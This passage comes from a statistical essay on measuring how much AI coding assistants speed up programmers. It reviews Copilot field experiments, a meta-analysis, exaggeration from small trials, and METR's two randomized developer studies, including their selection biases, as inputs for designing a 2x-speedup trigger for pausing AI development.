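If Copilot made coding 2.26 times as fast and coding took up 37% of the working week, then by Amdahl's law the whole job would be only 1.26 times as fast. The results of the field experiments and the web-server trial could therefore both be correct. The field experiments show that Copilot fell far short of doubling its users' overall output, at least as measured by pull requests. Only trials that time single tasks, as Google's did, can provide evidence against a doubling on those tasks.

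### What the studies show when combined

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 productivity estimates from 14 studies, including the three above. Because the studies used different outcomes, it converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between working with and without AI in standard deviations. The pooled effect was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58.

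The pooled effect of 0.33 standard deviations can't be converted exactly into a speedup, but data from the Google trial allow a rough estimate. The natural logarithms of its task times had a standard deviation of 0.69. A doubling of speed changes the logarithm by 0.693, or about 1 standard deviation, so an effect of 0.33 corresponds to a speedup of about 1.26x.

Results vary widely around the average, and Maier and colleagues attribute 99% of this variation to real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. They estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.47 across studies, so the effect in a new study of this kind could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.6 to 1.3. Laboratory experiments averaged 0.73, company studies 0.19 and open-source studies, which include METR's trial of 16 programmers, 0.01. The pooled estimate did not rise as newer studies came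 in, but the literature search ended in December 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about the AI systems of 2026.

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature and considered pooling results in a statistical meta-analysis infeasible for now. They also found that positive results were more common when studies asked for people's impressions than when they measured objective outcomes. Impressions are a weak check. In the web-server trial, participants who had used Copilot estimated an average productivity gain of 35%, and so did those who had only watched a one-minute video about it.

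### Why a significant result from a small trial is often too large

If a trial is noisy and the true effect is modest, only an overestimate can be statistically significant. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type M (magnitude) error. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect. They warn that exaggeration becomes a problem when power, the chance of a significant result, is below 50%.

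The calculation needs a standard error and an assumed true effect. Peng and colleagues report an interval that extends 34 percentage points on each side of their estimate, so the standard error is 34/1.96, or about 17 points. Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumed effect come from outside the trial, because any exaggeration in the trial's own estimate would carry over into the calculation. The field experiments suggest a time saving of 20.6%, if pull requests are a fair guide to speed.

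In a trial this noisy, an estimated saving must reach 34%, or a 1.52x speedup, to be significant at 1.96 standard errors. If the true saving were 20.6%, an accurate estimate would therefore not be significant. The trial's power would be Φ(20.6/17.3 − 1.96), or about 22%, and the significant estimates would average a saving of 44%, about twice the true one. In 4 to 5% of all such trials, or about one in five of those with significant results, the estimate would be a saving of 50% or more, which would be reported as a doubling of speed.

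These figures depend heavily on the assumed truth:

| True saving | True speedup | Power | Average significant estimate | Chance of reporting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 1.26x | 22% | 44% saved | 4.5% |
| 30% | 1.43x | 41% | 46% saved | 12% |
| 40% | 1.67x | 64% | 50% saved | 28% |
| 50% | 2x | 82% | 55% saved | 50% |

If the true saving on the web-server task was 40%, for example, a reported doubling would be unremarkable and the exaggeration fairly small.

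Daniel Lakens, a psychologist who works on research methods, considers Type M calculations unnecessary. In *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"* (2025), he prefers teaching people to work out the smallest estimate that could be significant, which for this trial is the 34% above. Gelman replied that he and his colleagues developed the calculations mainly to understand what happens when people select results for statistical significance. Both approaches lead to much the same warning about this trial.

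The argument depends on selection, because if researchers reported every trial regardless of its result, the estimates would average out to the true effect. The point-estimate rule also selects trials, since only estimates of 2x or more set off the trigger. With a true saving of 20.6%, the estimates that raised a false alarm would average a 57% saving, close to the 55.8% that Peng and colleagues found. Requiring developers to publish every trial would keep unimpressive results on record, but the estimates that set off the trigger would still be too large on average.

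### Signs of selection in the published studies

Maier and colleagues looked for evidence that studies with unimpressive results had gone unpublished. Less precise studies tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if small studies were published only when their results were striking. But when Maier and colleagues used a second method, which estimates how many studies are missing, they found none. They suggest that the pattern may reflect real differences between studies. Laboratory experiments tend to be small and to use short, well-defined tasks, so the same pattern could arise without any missing studies.

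They also rated the web-server trial as having a high risk of bias. The productivity estimates with a higher risk of bias averaged 0.50, compared with 0.08 for those with a lower risk, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Leaving out one experiment raised the combined gain in Cui and colleagues' main result from 21% to 26%. Accenture had abandoned the experiment, an earlier test of Copilot, after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. The estimated effect was 39% *fewer* pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. The researchers excluded the experiment because data on who had used Copilot were missing, and they described it in an appendix. They had a good reason to exclude it, but a less scrupulous team could have dropped it without anyone noticing.

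### A lucky sample or an easy task

Chance could explain the gap between the web-server trial and Google's. The two estimated time savings differ by 35 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is about 21 points. If both trials had the same true effect, their estimates would differ by at least this much about 9% of the time.

The task was also probably unusually easy for AI. OpenAI had trained the model behind Copilot on public code, which contains many simple web servers, and participants had precise instructions and no large existing program to understand. Google's engineers had to work with unfamiliar files and internal systems. The larger effects in laboratory experiments are consistent with this explanation. Peng and colleagues cautioned that the benefits might vary between tasks and that they had not studied work on large shared projects.

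But the Google trial differed from the web-server trial in its participants and AI tool as well as its task. Paradis and colleagues think their estimate was smaller most likely because they studied full-time Google engineers instead of freelancers. The evidence on whether less experienced programmers gain more is inconsistent. They seemed to in the web-server trial and at Microsoft, but at Google the senior engineers gained slightly more, if anything. Maier and colleagues had planned to compare different types of task but could not find a meaningful way to classify them.

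Repeating the original task with several hundred similar programmers and the same version of Copilot would help show whether chance or the task explains the large original result. A saving near 21% would point to chance, and one near 56% would point to the task. The larger studies make it very unlikely that Copilot doubled programmers' output in general, but none of them ran this test, so we can't tell from them how much of the original result was luck.

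If the tool's true speedup on the web-server task was 2.26x, but it sped up most other programming by only a quarter, a larger trial would make a false alarm more likely. Under the point-estimate rule, the chance of one would rise from 66% with a standard error of 0.30 on the log scale to 94% with a standard error of 0.08. Preventing it would require a broader set of tasks, chosen to represent the work the trigger is meant to cover.

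## METR's trial of 16 developers: what its precision could and could not settle

The web-server trial had six times as many participants as METR's trial of AI coding tools in early 2025, yet its standard error on the log scale was about six times as large. METR's trial was more precise mainly because each developer did many tasks, some with AI and some without. It measured the average effect on those 16 people precisely enough that it would almost certainly have detected a doubling. But a trigger for a pause would usually concern a larger group of researchers, and the same data give a less precise estimate for that group, by an amount that depends on how much the effect of AI varies from person to person.

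### The trial and its result

Becker and colleagues recruited developers who maintained large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour, so they had no financial reason to rush. The coin flips allowed AI on 136 tasks and ruled it out on 110. When allowed to use AI, the developers mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded times included time spent on revisions after other developers had reviewed their work.

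The researchers also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result. Both groups expected AI to save time. The developers expected this too, and still believed after the trial that it had.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' prediction | 39% less | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32x |
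| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured | 19% more (2% to 39% more) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |

The whole measured interval lies below 1x, so none of the four rules would have triggered a pause. This includes the precaution rule, which requires a pause unless there is evidence against a doubling.

Becker and colleagues repeated the analysis in many ways and kept finding a slowdown, whereas a doubling of speed would have cut task time by 50%. Among developers who completed every task they had committed to, AI increased task time by 21%. When the researchers timed tasks from screen recordings instead of the developers' own reports, the increase was 25%. About 12% of tasks had no recorded revision time because nobody had reviewed the work yet, and extreme assumptions about the missing times gave increases of 14% and 23%.

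The result applies to the AI tools of early 2025. METR (2026) thought it likely that AI was helping developers more by early 2026, but its second trial, in late 2025, provided only very weak evidence of how much more.

### Why the developers forecast each task first

The tasks ranged from minutes to hours, and the regression uses the forecasts to remove part of that variation. For tasks done without AI, the forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.59. If the same correlation holds for the logarithms, the forecasts account for 0.59², or about 35%, of the variance, and using them reduces the standard error to √0.65 = 0.81 times its size without them. METR would have needed about 377 tasks instead of 246 to get the same precision without forecasts. With 246 tasks and no forecasts, an estimate of 19% more time would have had an interval from 2% less to 44% more, and METR could not have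 claimed a slowdown.

Forecasts also correct for chance differences in difficulty between the two groups of tasks. The tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. Without adjusting for this difference, average times were 34% longer when AI was allowed. Dividing the ratio of 1.34 by 116/106 gives 1.22, close to the 1.19 from the regression.

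This adjustment is safe only because the developers made their forecasts before each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. A developer who already knew that a task allowed AI might have given a more optimistic forecast, and adjusting for it could have hidden part of AI's effect or created a false one.

### What size of effect the trial could detect

The standard error follows from the published 95% interval, which runs from 1.02 to 1.39. The natural logarithms of these endpoints, 0.020 and 0.329, are 0.309 apart. A 95% interval spans 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error on the log scale is 0.309/3.92, or about 0.079.

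This also gives the residual spread σ, which is how far individual tasks typically fell from the regression's prediction on the log scale. For a comparison of 136 tasks with 110,

0.079 ≈ σ × √(1/136 + 1/110) = 0.128σ

so σ is about 0.62. Even after the adjustment for forecasts, it was common for a task to take little more than half the predicted time, or nearly twice as long. The average over 246 tasks is precise although the individual tasks are very noisy.

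A true doubling is 0.693/0.079 = 8.8 standard errors from zero. The any-speedup rule requires an estimate only 1.96 standard errors above zero, so the trial would miss a doubling only if its estimate came out almost seven standard errors too low, which sampling error would practically never cause. The trial also had 80% power to detect a true speedup as small as 1.25x.

The proof rule demands more. Its cutoff is 0.693 + 1.96 × 0.079. For 80% of estimates to pass a cutoff, the true value has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, which here gives

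0.693 + (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.079 = 0.914

or a speedup of 2.5x. At a true speedup of 2.2x, which is already past the threshold, the proof rule would miss about three times in four. A developer could run a trial as precise as METR's, observe a best estimate of 2.2x and still not have to pause.

These calculations concern the effect of being allowed to use AI. In the screen recordings that METR labelled, developers used no AI on 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and they used it on 3 of the 54 tasks where it was not. Suppose AI doubled speed on tasks where developers used it and had no effect on the others. The two groups of tasks would differ in AI use by about 78 percentage points, so the trial would on average measure a log speedup of 0.78 × 0.693 = 0.54, or 1.72x. The any-speedup rule would still easily detect this speedup, but the point-estimate rule would fire in only 3% of trials instead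 of half. A trigger based on the point-estimate rule therefore needs to specify whether 2x refers to being allowed to use AI or to using it.

### From 16 developers to researchers in general

METR's published confidence interval accounts for chance in which tasks were assigned to allow AI, but not in which developers took part. It uses HC3 robust standard errors, which allow the noise to be larger for some tasks than for others but treat every task as independent.

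Clustered standard errors drop that last assumption and allow for similar results across one developer's tasks. A developer who gains a lot from AI on one task will probably gain on the next, so 15 tasks from one developer provide less information about developers in general than one task from each of 15 developers.

Becker and colleagues explain their choice in a footnote. They did not pick developers at random, and they assigned AI use task by task. According to guidance from the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues, this design does not necessarily call for clustering, even if tasks by the same developer are correlated. Becker and colleagues add that clustering is appropriate for anyone willing to treat the developers as a random sample.

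This choice is defensible for a study of what happened to 16 people, but it suits a trigger for pausing less well. A laboratory could draw participants at random from its staff and then use clustered errors, but METR had no comparable way to sample the world's developers. It searched professional networks, online forums and popular projects, got 51 replies to an interest survey and narrowed these to about 20 people who were suitable and available, some of whom later left the study. Changing how the standard error is calculated would not make this group a random sample of AI researchers.

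Becker and colleagues report that clustered errors gave similar intervals. Their somewhat wider interval came from a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 16 developers at random from the original 16, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then redraws each one's tasks. The spread of the resulting estimates indicates the uncertainty. This method partly counts the noise between tasks twice, because redrawing developers already brings in the noise in each person's average. It would give a wider interval even if AI had exactly the same effect on everyone.

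With only 16 developers, clustered standard errors can be too small. The method estimates the variation between developers from their residuals, which are smaller than the true errors because the regression was fitted to the same developers. A few developers with many tasks can make this worse. Becker and colleagues also tried clustered standard errors with corrections for this bias and again got similar results.

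A standard error estimated from 16 people is uncertain, so researchers often also replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier, usually 2.13 for 16 clusters. With the standard error unchanged, METR's interval would then run from 0.6% to 41% more time, which barely excludes zero. Even with the original multiplier, a standard error 13% larger would be enough for the interval to include zero, and the trial would no longer show a statistically significant slowdown.

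The evidence against a doubling is much stronger. The standard error would have to be 0.44, more than five times the published value, for the confidence interval to reach a 2x speedup.

### How much people differ

If a trial is to describe people outside it, its standard error has to include the between-person spread, τ. With 16 people who each do a similar number of tasks, the combined standard error is roughly

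s = √(0.079² + τ²/16)

The first term comes from noise in the tasks and the second from the choice of people. When the typical speedup is 2x, a τ of 0.5 means that about two thirds of people have speedups between 1.2x and 3.3x. A τ of 0.8 widens that range to between 0.9x and 4.5x, and AI would slow down about one person in five.

| τ | Standard error | Any-speedup rule: misses at 2x | Precaution rule: false alarms at 1.5x | Proof rule: true speedup needed for 80% power |
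|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.079 | about 0% | 5% | 2.5x |
| 0.5 | 0.148 | 0.3% | 51% | 3.0x |
| 0.8 | 0.215 | 10% | 73% | 3.7x |

The any-speedup rule remains fairly reliable, because a doubling is so far from zero speedup that the trial is more precise than it needs to be to tell them apart. The precaution rule loses much more reliability.

Even with unlimited tasks from the same 16 developers, the standard error could not fall below τ/4. When τ is 0.8, that minimum is 0.2, and the any-speedup rule would still miss 7% of doublings.

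The formula also slightly understates the standard error for METR's trial, because one developer completed 28 tasks and another only two. When every task counts equally, developers who completed more tasks have more influence on the average, so the 16 developers provide about as much precision as 13.5 who each completed the same number. At a τ of 0.8, this raises the standard error to 0.23 and the miss rate to 15%.

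The estimate would be even less precise if the trial assigned developers instead of tasks, so that each person worked either always or never with AI. METR notes that such a design has less power to detect effects. Only eight of the 16 developers would use AI, so the second term would become τ²/8. At a τ of 0.8, the standard error would be at least 0.29, and higher if the two groups differed in how fast they worked without AI.

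The trial's individual results offer little help in choosing τ. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect for each developer separately and found that AI slowed down 12 of the 16 (75%). The other four may have looked faster only by chance, because with about 15 noisy tasks each, an individual's estimate has a standard error of around 0.3. If AI had slowed everyone by exactly 19%, about five of the 16 would still be expected to look faster with AI. With a τ of 0.5, the expected number is about six, so the observed four is consistent with both cases.

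A correction to the paper shows how easily a result based on one developer can change. The only developer listed with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had completed tasks about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might turn the slowdown into a gain. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down. With both developers included, the estimated gain for experienced users is roughly zero.

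The clustered errors are more informative. If τ had been 0.5, they should have been nearly twice as large as the published error, and Becker and colleagues would be unlikely to have called the results similar. If clustering had raised the standard error to 0.10, τ would have been about 0.25. The true spread among these developers was probably well below 0.5, though a sample of 16 is too small to establish this firmly.

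A tool that doubles the typical person's speed could easily have effects that vary more from person to person than those of the early 2025 tools did. Some people might hand it whole tasks while others use it for small edits, and it might suit some people's work much better than others'. The spread in METR's trial is therefore a weak guide to the τ that a designer should assume near a 2x threshold.

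### Statistical objections and the replies

The day after METR released the trial, Recht (2025) argued in *Are developers finally out of a job* that its error bars were "made up". One complaint was that the interval ended very close to zero, which made the slowdown look fragile. In a later post about communicating its research, METR (2025) acknowledged that the interval came close to zero but remained confident in the trial's internal validity, meaning that it could identify the effect of AI on these tasks.

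Recht's deeper objection was that the developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. If they left the AI tasks until they were tired, fatigue would make those tasks take longer. They might also get better at using AI as they went along. The regression assumes that the noise in each task is independent of the noise in the others and of whether AI was allowed, and Recht thought the free choice of order made this assumption untenable. He doubted that the design could yield a precise estimate of the speedup.

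The paper lists task order as a possible source of bias. No developer reported saving one kind of task for a better time of day, but the researchers could not see everyone's full working routine and did not rule it out. They did test for learning by leaving out up to the first eight AI tasks that each developer completed, and the slowdown stayed about the same.

Recht's argument is a good reason to be cautious about the 19% slowdown, but it gives little reason to doubt that AI failed to double these developers' speed. For a true 2x speedup to look like a 19% slowdown (0.84x speed), fatigue and other influences would have had to make the AI tasks take 2.4 times as long as they otherwise would.

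He also objected that the model assumes the same speedup for everyone. With random assignment, however, the estimate still measures an average effect when individual effects differ. The assumption matters when someone applies the result to other people, which is when τ becomes relevant.

Recht asked METR to release a simple file with each task's developer, AI condition and time, so others could run their own checks. METR has since published the data, and Reinhart (2025) turned them into a teaching exercise, *Effect of AI on programming productivity*. Reinhart asks students whether the effect of AI should vary by developer and suggests a hierarchical model, which would estimate τ along with the average effect.

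The programmer Simon Willison suspected that the slowdown reflected a steep learning curve, since 56% of the developers had never used Cursor before. Nate Rush, a co-author of the study, replied that some earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more experience of their tools, so inexperience could not explain why METR's result differed. Over 90% of the developers had already prompted AI models, and most reviewers had considered prompting the main skill before they knew the result. Rush accepted that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours of use. He also pointed out that very experienced users may have become slower without AI, which would raise the measured speedup even if the AI were no better.

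As researchers come to depend on AI, a trial might measure a doubling partly because their unaided work has deteriorated. The laboratory would then be progressing more slowly than the result implied, and an alarm triggered at 2x would be premature.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, accounts for differences between studies as well as between people. It treats METR's trial as one of many that researchers could have run, with other participants, projects and ways of measuring time. A single trial can't show how much results vary from one trial to another, so the reanalysis takes its estimate of that variation from collections of trials in medicine and economics. It puts the probability that AI slows people down on average, across all such studies, at only 66% to 79%.

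Whether the reanalysis rules out a doubling depends on which other trials it uses to estimate how much effects vary from trial to trial. With economics trials, the 95% range for the average speedup is 0.34x to 2.26x, which includes a doubling. With medical trials, and also using how widely average effects differ between treatments, the range is 0.59x to 1.40x, which does not. Neither set of trials has much to do with programming, but the typical variation between the economics trials, 0.31, is close to that between studies of AI. The meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues found a spread of 0.47 standard deviations between studies, or about 0.32 on the log scale if one standard deviation is 0.69, as in the Google trial.

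METR's narrow interval therefore shouldn't reassure a laboratory whose researchers do different work with different tools. That laboratory would have to run its own trial on its own tasks, where this variation between studies matters much less.

### The gap between felt and measured speed

After the trial, the developers believed that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, while the measured speedup was 0.84x. They had overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5, a gap of 0.40 on the log scale. That is five standard errors if their average estimate is taken as exact, while the slowdown is 2.2 standard errors from zero. If τ were 0.5, the gap would be 2.7 standard errors and the slowdown 1.2. METR considered heading its main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup" because the overestimate was statistically clearer than the slowdown, and because it expected the overestimate to hold in more settings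 than the exact slowdown would.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The developers forecast each task separately but gave a single estimate for the whole study after finishing, in some cases weeks later. Their instructions also called the study the "METR Human Uplift Pilot", which may have encouraged them to expect a gain. Neither problem explains why outside experts, who had detailed information about the study, were even more optimistic.

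The developers' forecasts distinguished long tasks from short ones about equally well with and without AI. The developers also had some sense of where AI would help, since the slowdown disappeared on tasks where they had predicted the largest savings, of a third or more. They mainly misjudged the overall size of the effect, which is what a numerical trigger depends on.

If a laboratory's staff overestimated AI's help by the same factor, about 1.5, they would report a doubling when the true speedup was 1.34x. The factor could be quite different with newer tools, so dividing survey answers by 1.5 may not correct them. The developers in METR's trial on average mistook a slowdown for a speedup, even though they had years of experience with their projects and had just spent many hours working both with and without AI. That is some reason to doubt Davidson's expectation that people inside a laboratory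 would find it fairly obvious whether AI had doubled the pace of software progress.

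## METR's second trial: 57 developers and a narrow interval around a biased estimate

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer AI tools. The results would rule out a doubling of speed if they were reliable, but METR considers them unreliable, mainly because some developers stayed out of the trial, or kept tasks out of it, to avoid working without AI. A larger trial with the same problem would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

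### Two intervals that lie below 2x

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe the trial and why they distrust it. Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in the first trial and 47 were new. They had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks. The method was the same as in the first trial, but the new developers came from more varied projects, including smaller and less mature ones. METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

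| Group | Change in time with AI (95% interval) | Speedup (95% interval) | Standard error, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) | 0.14 |
| 47 new developers | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) | 0.06 |
| Both, weighted by precision | 6% less (17% less to 5% more) | 1.07x (0.95x to 1.20x) | 0.06 |

The standard errors come from the widths of the intervals, as for the first trial. The last row is calculated from the other two and assumes that AI had the same true effect on both groups.

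Taken at face value, the estimate for the returning developers is 3.4 standard errors below a doubling, and the estimate for the new developers is more than ten below. None of the four rules would have triggered a pause, not even the precaution rule.

Both groups' intervals include 1x, so these figures alone do not show that AI helped. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models cause "material acceleration", based partly on conversations with participants and on reasons to think the estimates are too low. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) criticizes posts that presented the 18% as a finding that AI boosts productivity.

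### Missing developers and missing tasks

During 2025, many open-source developers took up coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out whole programming tasks. METR then found it harder to recruit developers and keep them in the trial, because more of them did not want to do half their work without AI. The developers most optimistic about AI were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the difficulty, and that the pay cut probably contributed. If tasks averaged two hours, as in the first trial, paying the old rate for 800 tasks would have cost about $160,000 more.

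Developers who took part could still choose which tasks to submit. In surveys, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, a 10x speedup.

Developers' expectations about speedup can be badly wrong, as the first trial showed. Selection biases the estimate only if the people and tasks with high expected speedups also tend to have high true ones. The first trial provides some evidence that they do, because the slowdown disappeared on the tasks where developers had predicted the largest savings.

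A milder form of this selection affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended work, where AI might have helped more, because it was hard to describe as a neat task. But even if developers had withheld half of their tasks, AI would have had to speed those up nearly fivefold to offset the measured slowdown and bring the average across all tasks to 2x, which seems unlikely for the tools of early 2025.

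### Why more participants would not help

Suppose developers withhold a share q of their tasks. Let a be the average log speedup on the withheld tasks and b the average on the tasks they submit. Then

true average = q·a + (1 − q)·b

average the trial measures = b

bias = −q·(a − b)

Adding participants does not reduce the bias. If half the tasks have a 4x speedup but nobody submits them, and the other half have a 1.1x speedup, the true average (geometric mean) is √(4 × 1.1), or about 2.1x, but the trial would measure 1.1x.

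Under the precaution rule, a larger trial would make the error more likely. The rule is meant to miss a true doubling at most 2.5% of the time. In this example, it would miss a true 2.1x speedup 51% of the time with a standard error of 0.30, 98% of the time with 0.15, and almost always with 0.08. The noisiest trial does better only because its wider interval is more likely to include 2x.

The typical total error is √(bias² + s²), where s is the standard error. Here the bias is 0.65 on the log scale and the standard error is 0.06, so the total is also about 0.65. A trial four times as large would halve the standard error but leave the total at about 0.65. An unbiased trial with a standard error of 0.30 would typically have less than half the total error, even though its confidence interval would be five times as wide as the one here.

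METR thinks the selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. How much of a limit this is depends on the exact share. For the true average to be 2x despite the measured results, the withheld tasks would need these speedups:

| Share of tasks withheld | New developers (measured 1.04x) | Returning developers (measured 1.22x) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 700x | about 170x |
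| 20% | 27x | 14x |
| 30% | 9.2x | 6.3x |
| 50% | 3.8x | 3.3x |

If developers held back only a tenth of their tasks, it is not credible that the trial missed a doubling of speed. If they held back 30%, and those tasks resembled the one that AI could cut from 20 hours to two, the true average speedup would be slightly above 2x. The survey data are not enough to tell which case is closer, because METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back at least some tasks, and each of them may have held back only a few.

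These averages count every task equally, regardless of length. If all the tasks in the 4x and 1.1x example took equally long without AI, a developer's total working time would fall by 42%, an overall speedup of 1.73x. That speedup would be higher if the withheld tasks were longer than the others. A drafter who wants to cover working time therefore needs to weight tasks by their length.

Missing developers cause a similar bias. Suppose the typical speedup is 2x, the between-person spread (τ) is 0.5, and the 30% of developers whom AI helps most refuse to take part. The typical speedup among the rest is 1.56x. Their spread is also smaller, about 0.35, so a designer who used that figure to plan the next trial would recruit only about half as many people as a trial of the full population needs.

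If selection only ever lowers the estimate in a trial like this, an estimate well above 2x would be a strong reason for an alarm, since the true speedup would probably be higher still. An estimate below 2x would give little reassurance.

### Problems with the tasks that developers did submit

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If people give up on the tasks that are taking longest, the remaining times understate how long work takes without AI. Suppose AI doubles speed on every task, task times vary around their forecasts as much as they did in the first trial, and developers abandon the slowest fifth of their tasks without AI. The measured speedup would then be about 1.6x. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts would not correct this, because the abandoned tasks are the ones that ran over their forecasts.

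Measuring time is also harder when people use agents. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on something unrelated while they waited, then had trouble saying how long the first task had taken. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand. With an agent, it still takes two hours but needs only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. The speedup is 1x measured by elapsed time and 6x measured by attention. For a trigger based on how much work a laboratory can do, attention seems the better measure, but elapsed time still matters if the next experiment has to wait for the result.

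METR (2026) explored estimating this attention from records of its own staff's work with Claude Code, by adding up the 10-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. The ratio still requires an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without AI, and the method includes no randomly chosen work done without AI on which to base that estimate.

Developers also told METR that the quality of their work, including how much documentation and testing they added, differed between the two conditions. If someone uses the time AI saves to write more tests, the task takes just as long and the trial records no gain. The trial can also overstate the gain if AI produces worse code that needs repair months later.

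Agents could push the estimate up by making some tasks worth doing that people would otherwise have skipped, since AI tends to be fast at those tasks. METR (2026), describing a survey of technical workers, warns that such tasks can inflate measures of speed without adding as much value. Suppose half the tasks in a trial are extras of this kind, with a 4x speedup, and the other half are work people did before AI, with a 1.1x speedup. The trial would measure 2.1x and set off a false alarm if the trigger is meant to cover the work people did before AI.

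METR still expects its estimate to be too low on balance, because developers clearly avoided tasks they would hate to do without AI. But the estimate could also be inflated, so even one above 2x would need a check on which tasks developers had submitted.

### A reanalysis that allows for the missing work

METR released the trial's data, so others can examine how much the effect varied. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) first repeated the main calculation for the whole sample and found that tasks took 6% less time with AI, the same as the combined estimate above. TFD then looked for tasks and people with larger gains.

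AI reduced the time taken by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the other tasks. TFD also fitted a model that estimates a separate effect for each developer and pulls noisy estimates towards the average. The largest estimated gain for any developer was a 25% reduction in time, a speedup of 1.33x.

To allow for selection, TFD assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing and that they resembled the high end of those observed. The calculation has three steps:

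1. Average the overall saving with a saving 7 points higher, the difference between the two types of task. This gives about 10%.
2. Do the same for the developer with the largest gain, averaging 25% and 32%. This gives about 29%.
3. Average the two results, which gives roughly 20%.

A 20% saving is a speedup of 1.25x, so even this deliberately generous allowance falls well short of a doubling. But TFD says it cannot correct for missing observations, and it does not present the 20% figure as a best guess. The reanalysis also gives no intervals, and TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference. The cutoff favours long tasks over tasks with a high expected speedup. It would include a ten-hour task that AI was expected to shorten to nine hours, but not a one-hour task that AI was expected to shorten to ten minutes.

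The largest weakness is the assumption that the missing work resembles the most favourable work in the sample. Developers said they held tasks back because they expected AI to be unusually helpful with them. If that is right, the submitted tasks include few or no examples of what is missing, and reanalysing them cannot reveal whether the speedup on the missing tasks was 1.5x or 10x. The reanalysis still shows that AI's effect varied in the direction METR suspected, which makes some underestimation more likely.

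### Designs that reduce selection

METR's *Progress Report* calls the method "now unreliable", and METR has listed several replacements. Bowley doubts that anyone can still run an effective controlled experiment when everyone uses AI. That seems too pessimistic given these alternatives, though each gives up some precision or realism.

METR could run shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps pay developers more. A developer who would refuse to work without AI on half their tasks for several months might agree to it for a few days. But a shorter experiment leaves time for fewer tasks, which raises the standard error, and it excludes projects that take weeks.

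Some people may be unwilling to work without AI even for a weekend. METR helped organize a hackathon in San Francisco that randomly assigned 37 teams to work with or without AI, as The Decoder's *"Man vs. Machine" hackathon split teams into human and AI-assisted* reports. Several people dropped out after learning that they were on a team without AI, according to Briefly's *Inside the Man vs. Machine Hackathon*. Three teams from each side reached the final, but judges ranked the projects on qualities such as creativity and usefulness, so the results cannot be converted into a speedup.

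Another option is to assign everyone the same task, as the web-server trial did, so that participants cannot hold back the tasks where AI helps most. They can still refuse to take part, and the result may not carry over to other work. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off between realism and scale, since studies where developers bring their own work tend to be small.

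Using many fixed tasks would make the result less dependent on any one of them. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal on LessWrong, suggests a set of 50 tasks that take about an hour each with AI. Testing each new model would cost roughly $10,000, or perhaps ten times that with experts in a field such as AI research. Each test would need different engineers, because people are faster at tasks they have already solved. The $10,000 covers only the work with AI, so researchers would need to measure separately how long the tasks take without it.

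METR could also randomize developers instead of tasks. This would remove one reason to hold tasks back, since developers would no longer worry about which condition each task might get. Researchers could count the developers who quit after assignment, whereas they never see a task that a developer decides not to submit. But this design is less precise, and METR expects more developers to decline to take part, since half of them would have to do everything without AI.

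A rough comparison for 57 people shows how much precision is lost. It assumes that τ is 0.5 and that people also differ by 0.3 on the log scale in how fast they work relative to their forecasts. For the fixed task, it uses the spread of task times from Google's trial.

| Design | Approximate standard error | Precaution rule: false alarms at 1.5x |
|---|---|---|
| Own tasks, randomized task by task | 0.09 | 10% |
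| Own tasks, randomized by developer | 0.14 | 44% |
| One fixed task per person | 0.18 | 65% |

The false-alarm rates assume no bias, which makes the first design look better than it is. Its false-alarm rate is 10%, but it could miss a doubling altogether if the laboratory's staff held back their best tasks. With the fixed task, most true speedups of 1.5x would set off a false alarm. The laboratory could reduce that by recruiting more people, but a larger sample would not correct the first design's bias from withheld tasks.

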